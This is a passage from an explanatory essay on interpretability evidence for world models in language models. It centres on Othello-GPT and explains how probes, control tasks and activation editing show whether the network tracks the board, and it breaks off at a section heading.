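# Probes, activation patching and sparse features as evidence for world models in language models

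## World models, Othello-GPT and the tools used to look inside

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence. During training, it repeatedly receives the beginning of a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next item. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the item that came next in the passage. The procedure uses only the text, not the people, places or events it describes. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained this way still forms an internal model of them.

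On one view, the network only collects surface statistics, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a long list of correlations with no causal model of what produced the sequence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) gives an example from image classification in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A network that sorted photos of skin lesions into benign and malignant had learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy, because the training photos with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. That shortcut works only on similar photos. Similarly, some researchers attribute the success of language models to complex associations among words and to "approximate retrieval" of patterns from the training data, as Mitchell (2023) reports in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*.

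Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds the opposite view. He argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that predicts text accurately learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

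Both sides expect fluent output, so it cannot show which is right. A better test uses a world small enough to describe completely, such as a board game, so that researchers can compare the description with what is inside the network.

### What counts as a world model

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines world models as internal representations of the world that let a language model parse and produce language consistent with real-world knowledge and dynamics. Mitchell's definition is stricter, requiring a compressed model that captures causal structure and that the system can run forward to make predictions.

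Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to define a world model in a way that experiments can test. A network contains one if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, converts its internal state into a simplified description of the world that produced the input. They add conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts the same description directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none extracts it from the output. It counts as "causal" if the description also accounts for some varying aspect of the network's output. Predictive accuracy is not among the conditions. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say the table contains a model of the game.

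A world model here means an internal representation that the network uses to predict and from which an observer can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, the same term means a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner can use such a component to test actions before taking any. The representational sense covers only the present state, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A network could therefore represent a game board perfectly and still be unable to work out what would happen three moves later.

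Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale for these differences, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a static map, followed by an orrery (a clockwork model whose planets move). The highest is a simulator that can be used to answer questions such as what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place their own definition at the level of the map. Mitchell compares an easily readable game board to the orrery because its contents change from move to move.

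### Inside a transformer

Othello-GPT, the running example in this field, uses the transformer architecture, as do most current language models. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can be words or pieces of words in English text, or moves in a game.

The network starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at every token position. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back in.

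A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to bring in a mixture of what their streams contain. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and writes to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

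Millière and Buckner compare the residual stream to an addressable memory, because attention heads can write to one part of the vector space and later heads can read from it. Researchers mostly look for world models in this stream. Its vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, and if the network computes the state of a game board, some activation ought to encode it.

### Othello-GPT

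Li and colleagues took their approach from a 2021 study by Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained language models on lists of chess moves and concluded, from the predicted moves alone, that the models seemed to track the board. Li and colleagues also wanted to examine what form any internal board might take, which the chess study had not done. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but its tree of possible games is still far too large to memorise.

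In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it outflanks at least one opposing disc, which means that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs runs from the new disc to another disc of the player's colour. All outflanked discs flip to the player's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

The first two moves of a game show why the board is hard to follow from a list of moves. At the start, Black holds D4 and E5, and White holds D5 and E4. In a game that Mitchell (2025) works through in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Black opens at E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5 and turns it black. White answers at D3, which traps the black disc on D4 between D3 and D5 and turns it white. The record of the game so far is "E3, D3", which doesn't mention either disc that changed color.

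Black may now play C4, because the white disc on D4 lies between C4 and Black's disc on E4. If D4 were still black, C4 would be illegal. D4 can never appear in the record of moves, because a disc occupies that square from the start and no one can play there. Anyone who wants to continue the record correctly has to work out the colour of D4 from moves on other squares. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) makes the general point that legality depends on the discs across the whole board, not on a local feature of the last move.

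Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves for training, and set aside about 3.8 million more for testing. Each game is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for every square except the four in the centre. The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its residual stream is 512 numbers wide. It isn't given the rules, the board or whose turn it is. The vectors for the 60 tokens start out random, so they don't initially encode facts such as C4 being next to B4. Because the moves are random, knowing how to play well doesn't help predict them, and the best a predictor can do is identify the legal moves and divide the probability among them.

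The same team trained a second version on championship games between human players. They measured legality by checking whether the network's highest-ranked move was allowed at each position in the test games.

| Training data | Highest-ranked move illegal |
| --- | --- |
| None (untrained network) | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 5.17% |
| Random games | 0.01% |
| Random games, with every game that opens at C5 removed | 0.02% |

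This test is lenient because most positions allow several legal moves and the network has to predict only one, so it could track a good part of the board incorrectly and still pass. The gap between championship and random games is also hard to interpret. The two online archives supplied about 140,000 championship games, of which four fifths went into training, so that version learned from less than a hundredth as many games as the version trained on random games. Its 5.17% error rate could reflect the smaller training set, the fact that strong players avoid many legal moves, or both.

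The last row matters most for the dispute because it tests the sceptical explanation that Othello-GPT has stored its training games and matches each new list of moves against them. The size of the game tree already makes this implausible for whole games, but a test game and a training game may well share their first several moves. Li and colleagues therefore built another set of 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, C5, and so a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set has no stored list starting with C5 to match against, yet its error rate barely changed.

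I would not read more into the figure than that. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some boards in the test games may have occurred in training. Their argument is about input sequences, which are all that the network receives. The experiment is also limited by the symmetry of the starting position, which makes the branch that opens at C5 a rotated or mirrored copy of each of the other three. The test games therefore contained new move sequences but no fundamentally new kind of position. To exploit the symmetry, a network would still have had to learn how the squares relate to one another, so it could not have relied on recall alone.

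The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5, on an Othello task and concluded that all of them learned both to play and to represent the layout of the board.

### Four tools and three questions

If Othello-GPT does not recall games, it must compute which moves are legal, but researchers cannot tell how from its behaviour alone. They use four main tools to look inside the model.

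A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network to predict a labelled property, such as whether square D4 is black, white or empty. In activation editing, researchers calculate a new value for an activation, for example by pushing it towards "D4 is black", and run the rest of the network from there.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model completing a sentence about the capital of Germany. If copying in a component's activation from a sentence about France changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the answer depends on.

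Researchers can find sparse features without labels. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then check whether any of those features correspond to something on the board.

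These tools bear on three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

**Is the state decodable?** Decoding which squares are occupied is almost trivial because, as Li and colleagues point out, this follows from which tokens have appeared in the move list. Colour is a harder test, because it depends on every flip since the disc was placed. Even an accurate probe, though, doesn't establish that the model represents the board or uses it to choose moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Othello player who hears a stream of nearly always legal moves, then discovers two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current game. The player would naturally conclude that whoever calls the moves is using the seeds to keep track. Millière and Buckner instead imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument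 might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond does not represent anything. Mitchell was unimpressed by the first Othello results for a related reason, which is that a powerful probe might compute the board from a compressed copy of the move list.

To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. Suppose that after "E3, D3" they change the network's internal representation of D4 from white to black without changing the list of moves. If Othello-GPT uses that information, C4 should drop out of its predicted moves. Freeborn also distinguishes between showing that information is present, which is mainly what probes do, and showing that behaviour depends on it, which mainly takes interventions.

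**Does behaviour follow one consistent state?** The network might use information about the board without combining it into a single board state. It could rely on many local rules that each work for a few squares and sometimes conflict. Quanta Magazine compares this to the blind men and the elephant, with researchers looking for the whole animal and finding a piece of snake here and some rope there. Editing one square could then change the predictions exactly as the rules of Othello require, even if the network still gave different predictions for two lists of moves that lead to the same board and so allow the same continuations.

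## What probes can decode from the activations

To find out whether Othello-GPT keeps an internal board, researchers usually start by training a probe to predict the state of a square from the network's activations. They run a list of moves through the frozen network and save the activation at one layer after each move. A short program uses the rules of Othello to compute the true board after each move. Each saved activation, paired with the true state of the square, is one training example. If the probe can then predict the square's state from activations outside its training set, that state is decodable at that layer.

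How much a probing result proves depends on the probe. A weak probe can miss a board state that the network represents, and the research on Othello-GPT includes a clear case of this. A powerful probe can also compute a board state that the network never computed, a problem argued over at length in the same research.

### The linear probe and the two-layer probe

The simplest common probe is linear:

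p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation, a list of 512 numbers, and W is a table of weights that the probe learns. Multiplying them gives three weighted sums, which are the scores for "black", "white" and "empty". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Training adjusts W to raise the probability of the correct label. Each row of W is also a list of 512 numbers, so it defines a direction in activation space, and its score is high when the activation points in that direction.

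Li and colleagues trained linear probes at each of the eight layers, using four fifths of the examples for training and the rest for testing. Their best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, or about 13 squares per board. They then tried a slightly more powerful probe with two layers:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ produces a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. The zeroing lets the probe respond to combinations such as "A or B but not both", which no single weighted sum can capture. At its best layer, this probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

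The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong after each layer. The untrained network has the same architecture as Othello-GPT but random weights.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Two-layer, untrained | Two-layer, championship games | Two-layer, random games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
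| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.1 percentage points, so luck in training the probes doesn't explain the gaps. Training the network on Othello barely helped the linear probe but greatly improved the two-layer probe's results. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

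For the network trained on random games, the two-layer probe's error falls steadily up to layer 7 and then rises. This would fit a network that builds up the board over several layers and uses the last one mainly to score the next move, although the probe results alone can't establish this. Probes were less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or had stayed the same for a long time than on squares in between. Li and colleagues interpret this as a delay before the network updates a square, followed later by forgetting.

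### Why the linear probes failed

A probe with an error rate of 20% to 25% gets most of its accuracy from telling occupied squares from empty ones. An Othello game starts with 60 empty squares and usually ends with none, so on average about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on that 47% plus half of the remaining 53%, which gives an accuracy of 73.5% and an error rate of 26.5%.

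Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73% on the untrained network and 77% to 80% on the one trained on random games. They were therefore reading occupancy and only a little about colour. (Li and colleagues put the error rate of always answering "empty" at 47%, which would mean that 53% of squares are empty. The count of discs suggests that they swapped the two figures. With 53% of squares empty, the coin-toss score would be about 76%, and the conclusion would be the same.)

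Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so instead of labelling each disc by colour, they labelled it "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They trained linear probes on the same trained network's activations from 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others.

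| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. The simpler probe with the right labels was more accurate than the more powerful probe with the wrong ones.

The reason is that a disc's colour is the product of two numbers. The first is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The second is +1 if the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours". Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

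| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose the network stores the turn and the owner, each along its own direction. A linear probe can compute a × owner + b × turn + k and output "black" when the result is positive. It gets the first and last rows right only if a + b + k and −a − b + k are both positive. Their sum is 2k, so k must be positive. It gets the middle rows right only if −a + b + k and a − b + k are both negative. Their sum is also 2k, so k must be negative. Since k can't be both, no choice of weights gets every row right.

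A weighted sum could still get three of the four rows right, but training doesn't produce one because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the four cases are equally common, the loss is lowest when a, b and k are all zero. The probe then gives black and white equal probability for every disc, which is the coin toss in the calculation above. In real games the cases are not quite equally common, because the player who has just moved has also just gained discs. Slightly more of the board therefore tends to be "yours" than "mine", so the turn alone weakly predicts colour. This may account for some of the margin above 73.5%.

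*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda came across the pattern in about 20 hours of work. He noticed a layer 5 neuron that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. He then trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on those with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions and transferred fairly well to the other player's positions once he flipped its answers. The two probes' directions were nearly negatives of each other. A single probe trained on all positions with colour labels therefore has to fit two opposite directions, which cancel.

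Nanda reports that before this result, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the two-layer probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a nonlinear one. Olah was right. Nanda guesses that the probe read off whose turn it was and who owned the disc, then multiplied the two itself. If so, the probe did a small part of the computation that researchers had attributed to the network.

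The new labels move this multiplication from the probe to the experimenter, who has to know whose turn it is. They don't help with the hard part of tracking an Othello board, which is following the flips, because the turn almost always alternates from one move to the next and contains no information about which discs have flipped.

The episode also limits what a failed linear probe can show. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A linear probe for distance would fail on that neuron, while one for squared distance would succeed. The failure would show only that the network doesn't store distance linearly. It could still store the information in a form that suits the calculation better.

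Nanda and colleagues also decoded other properties with the same linear method. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% after them. Another probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which balances missed squares against false alarms) of up to 97.1%. Probes decode the board less accurately towards the end of a game, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network struggles to compute the full board at that stage or no longer needs to.

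### Structure among the directions

The linear probes provide 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Each square has its own weights, so nothing in the probes' design encodes that D4 is next to D5, or that "mine" on D4 is the same property as "mine" on H8. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tested whether the 192 directions could come from a smaller set of shared parts.

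They borrowed a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in vectors. Each square gets a vector r and each state gets a vector f. To record that a square is in a certain state, the scheme multiplies every entry of r by every entry of f and arranges the products in a table, written r fᵀ. The sum of 64 such tables represents the whole board. The probe learns to produce a table of this size from the activation x and to read the squares from it:

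B = M(x)

score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

M is a linear map that turns the activation into the table B. The second line multiplies B by the vector for square s on one side and the vector for state c on the other, which gives one score for that square and state. A softmax over the three states then turns the scores into probabilities, as in an ordinary linear probe.

This sharing reduces the number of weights the probe needs. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights. If the square vectors have d entries and the state vectors have e, the structured probe has 64d + 3e + 512de weights. With d = 52 and e = 2, that is 56,582, about 58% of the linear probe's count, and Lee and colleagues still measured an accuracy of 99%. Two entries are enough for three states because adding the same number to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only two differences between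 the scores matter. In the learned state vectors, one axis separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Once training has fixed r, f and M, each score is still a weighted sum of the activation. Lee and colleagues could therefore work out the direction that the structured probe uses for each square and state:

w(s, c) = Mᵀ vec(r(s) f(c)ᵀ)

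Here M is written as an ordinary matrix, and vec lays out the table as one long list. With 64 entries in each square vector, the recovered directions almost perfectly matched those of separately trained linear probes. This is weak evidence, because a probe with as many dimensions as there are squares can give each square its own dimension and store the linear probe in another form. Smaller probes give better evidence because they have to share dimensions between squares. With 56 entries, the recovered directions were still very similar to those of the linear probes.

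Lee and colleagues tested whether generic compression of the linear probe would do as well as the structured probe, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer numbers. At about the same size as the structured probe, the compressed linear probe was right on only 85% of squares, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. So splitting the directions into squares and states fits them better than generic compression does.

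The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which Lee and colleagues had not built into the probe. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board, and row and column distances explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the vectors. They also trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up random vectors for the squares and their true states. Row and column distances then explained 24% of the variation, and only 3% when the board states had independent random colours for each square. Both comparison probes reached 99% accuracy on their own data, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished Othello-GPT's activations from an artificial code with no board geometry built in.

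Lee and colleagues' result concerns how an observer can break down the directions. They don't claim that Othello-GPT itself uses tensor products or has separate spaces for squares and colours. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe of this kind requires the researcher to know in advance which structure to look for.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for shared structure by comparing whole networks. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges its information overall. They therefore trained no probes for the board. Instead, they ran the same moves through two language models and looked for a linear map that brought one model's final hidden states as close as possible to the other's:

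minimise ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

Yuan and Søgaard fitted a map between two models' hidden states. One version used matched positions from 1,000 games, and another used no matched pairs. The average cosine similarity after mapping, where 100% means that the vectors point in the same direction, ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs of models and datasets. They take this as stronger evidence for an Othello world model than the earlier probe results.

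That conclusion goes too far. The seven models make almost no illegal moves after training on the full set of random games, but the alignment results come from versions trained on only 20,000 games. Models trained on that many random games chose an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time. GPT-2 and Bart, whose mapped states had a similarity of 93%, made illegal moves 27% and 32% of the time. Two models can agree closely on how many moves have passed, or which squares are occupied, while both get the colours wrong. The abstract reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but the alignment results are similarities between models and don't measure whether either model represents the board correctly. The comparison suggests that different architectures learn similar things from Othello, but the probes are better evidence that those things include the board.

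### Is the probe doing the computing?

Mitchell objected to the first Othello results because a powerful probe might itself compute the board from the moves. This objection applies even to a very accurate probe.

Li and colleagues' test on an untrained network is a first check on whether the probe itself works out the board from the moves. The two-layer probe was wrong on at least 25.4% of squares, hardly better than a linear one. Attention passes along some information about earlier moves even when the weights are random, so a probe that could easily work out the board from the moves might be expected to succeed on the untrained network too.

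Another baseline in Nanda and colleagues' paper, a linear probe on an untrained network, looks less reliable. It scored only 34% to 37%, about what random guessing among three labels would give. A probe that always predicted "empty" would do better, and Li and colleagues' linear probes scored over 70% on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues don't explain the difference, so Li and colleagues' figures are the safer comparison.

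A linear probe can read disc ownership from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly. Ownership depends on chains of outflanked discs, which a single weighted sum of the moves can't follow, so the network must have done most of the computation before the probe received the activation. This largely answers the objection that training might only have taught the network to keep a cleaner record of the moves, which would make ownership easier to decode without the network computing any flips.

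#### Memorised labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also testing each probe on a control task, which it could solve only by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

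ELMo is a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence the word is in. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer, both tested on ELMo, were almost equally accurate on real tags, but their control scores were very different.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
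| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden-layer probe could memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

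Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer appears to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have made it easier for probes to identify the word itself and use that as a shortcut.

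Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially for all three probing methods it compared when they ran on a model with random weights. If learning the random tags depended only on the probe, accuracy should have been about the same on any representation. A low selectivity score can therefore partly reflect a representation in which words are easy to identify.

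Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues report a control task for Othello, and one would address only part of the concern. Hewitt and Liang's version detects a probe that memorises one answer per word. That kind of memorisation is less of a concern in Othello, because the same move can lead to a huge number of different boards. The more serious possibility is that the probe itself computes which discs are flipped, and a task built from random labels doesn't test for that directly.

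#### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should prefer weak probes. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a label T and a representation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy) can't be lower than it, so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a minimum value for the mutual information. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter estimate. On this view, researchers should use the best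 probe they can find, and they don't have to choose between saying that the representation encodes the property and saying that the probe has learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this framework, a network's vectors can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain just as much. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. As long as different lists produce different activations, the activations determine the board too, even in an untrained network. The activations of a network on which the probe gets 1.7% of squares wrong would then contain no more information about the board than those of a network on which it gets 25.4% wrong.

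The reply is that probing should test how easily the board can be extracted from the activations, rather than how much information about it they contain. Othello-GPT's later layers have limited computing power, and information that they can't extract can't help them choose a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear representations may arise because each neuron can pick out the properties it needs with a weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues also say that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

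In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov count the bits needed for one person to send the labels to another when both have the activations. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without using a probe. For a three-way choice such as mine, yours or empty, this takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so good predictions shorten the message. Both people retrain the probe on everything sent so far before compressing each new batch.

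The total is small when a probe learns to predict accurately from few examples, and large when it needs a lot of data or makes many mistakes. Voita and Titov found that this measure separated real linguistic tasks from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks even where accuracy hardly did. For Othello, the only similar evidence is rough. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes converged after about 100,000 training samples, out of 3.5 million games available, but it is hard to say how impressive that is without a learning curve for probes on an untrained network.

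#### Changing the rules

For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed examples of the grid before and after each program ran, followed by the program itself, but left out the states in between. A probe could still recover these intermediate states from the model's activations, and it became more accurate as the model trained.

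As in Othello, the model might have stored only the text of the program, leaving the probe to work out what the commands did. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meanings of the commands, for example by swapping what two of them do. They kept the programs and the model's activations the same, recalculated the robot's states under the new meanings, and trained a new probe to predict them. If the activations held only a record of the commands, the new probe should have been about as accurate as the original. It was clearly less accurate, which indicates that the model had already partly interpreted the commands under their original meanings.

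The comparison is valid only if the new meanings are no harder to compute than the old ones, and exchanging existing commands is a sensible way to keep the difficulty similar. An Othello version would keep the lists of moves, change the flipping rule and train probes on the resulting boards. This would be a useful check on the two-layer probe, which has more capacity to compute flips itself. The evidence from the linear probe is already fairly strong without it.

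### Decodable but not needed

A network can also compute a property, or preserve it from its input, without using it for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built datasets in which properties such as verb tense did not help with this judgement, but probes could still decode those properties. Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. In separate artificial tasks, probes recovered even properties that varied as random noise, with accuracy well above chance.

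One part of this objection applies less to Othello-GPT. Its move vectors start out random, so its board representation can't come from earlier training. The board is also plainly useful for predicting legal moves, whereas verb tense was not useful in those datasets. But the probes decode all 64 squares, and at any given moment many of those squares have no effect on which moves are legal. For example, a disc surrounded by other discs may not lie on any line that reaches a playable square. High probe accuracy on that disc can't show whether the network used its colour to predict the next move.

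Nanda and colleagues call probing correlational for this reason. To test whether the network uses the directions they had found with probes, they added those directions to its activations and checked whether its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

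## Editing the decoded board and measuring the moves

If Othello-GPT uses the board that probes decode, changing D4 from white to black in its activations after the moves "E3, D3" should remove C4 from its predicted moves. It should also add D2 and D6, because Black could then trap a white disc between D4 and either square.

### Following the probe's gradient

Li and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on Othello-GPT, using their two-layer probe to decide how to change each activation. An edit has five steps:

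1. Run the moves through Othello-GPT up to a chosen layer and take the activation x at the latest move.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it. Call the altered board B′.
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and adjust x until the probe decodes B′.
4. Put the adjusted activation back, run the next layer, and adjust that layer's output in the same way. Continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on B′.

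Step 3 reverses the training of a probe. Training keeps the activations fixed and changes the probe's weights to lower its loss L. An edit keeps the weights fixed and changes the activation:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, and L is large when that output disagrees with B′. The derivative gives how L changes with a small increase in each of the 512 numbers in x. Subtracting a small multiple α of the derivative from x raises the probability the probe assigns to B′, and several of these steps change the board the probe decodes.

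Step 4 is necessary because the edit affects only the activation at the latest move. The residual streams at earlier positions still contain information about the original board, and attention heads in later layers can carry it back to the latest position. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, and layer 6 restored the original colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the flip persisted.

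The layer where the edit starts also matters, and editing layers 4 to 8 worked best. Early layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and an edit that starts near the end leaves too few layers to compute new moves from the edited board.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 altered boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The null-intervention baseline scores the unedited network's moves against the altered board. It is needed because flipping one disc changes the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average, so much of the original prediction remains correct.

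| Altered boards | Errors without an edit | Errors with the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one illegal move in every 17 positions.

The unreachable boards directly test whether Othello-GPT relies on recall. The altered board in the D4 example is unreachable because each player always has three discs after two moves, but the edit gives Black four and White two. No training game continues from such a board. Othello-GPT still predicts the right moves on such boards, so it must apply something like the rules to the edited information.

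### Adding one direction

A gradient edit can find a different change for every position, and the two-layer probe does some computing of its own. Nanda and colleagues used a much more restricted edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + α w(square, mine)

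They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors per position over 1,000 test cases.

| Edit | No edit | Two-layer probe, gradient steps | Linear probe, addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The addition can't adapt to the rest of the board, yet it works at least as well as the gradient method. This is good evidence that the network itself uses a direction close to the probe's to determine who owns a disc. It also supports the "mine" and "yours" labels, for which the main evidence until then had been probe accuracy.

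Nanda and colleagues also tested the direction for "flipped by the latest move". They subtracted it for a disc that had just flipped, which should make the network treat the disc as still having its old colour. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore seems to use its record of recent flips, though this edit worked less well than changing the owner directly.

As with the gradient method, Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers for the predictions to change. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers repair the edited computation, a behaviour researchers call the Hydra effect.

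### Edits at one layer

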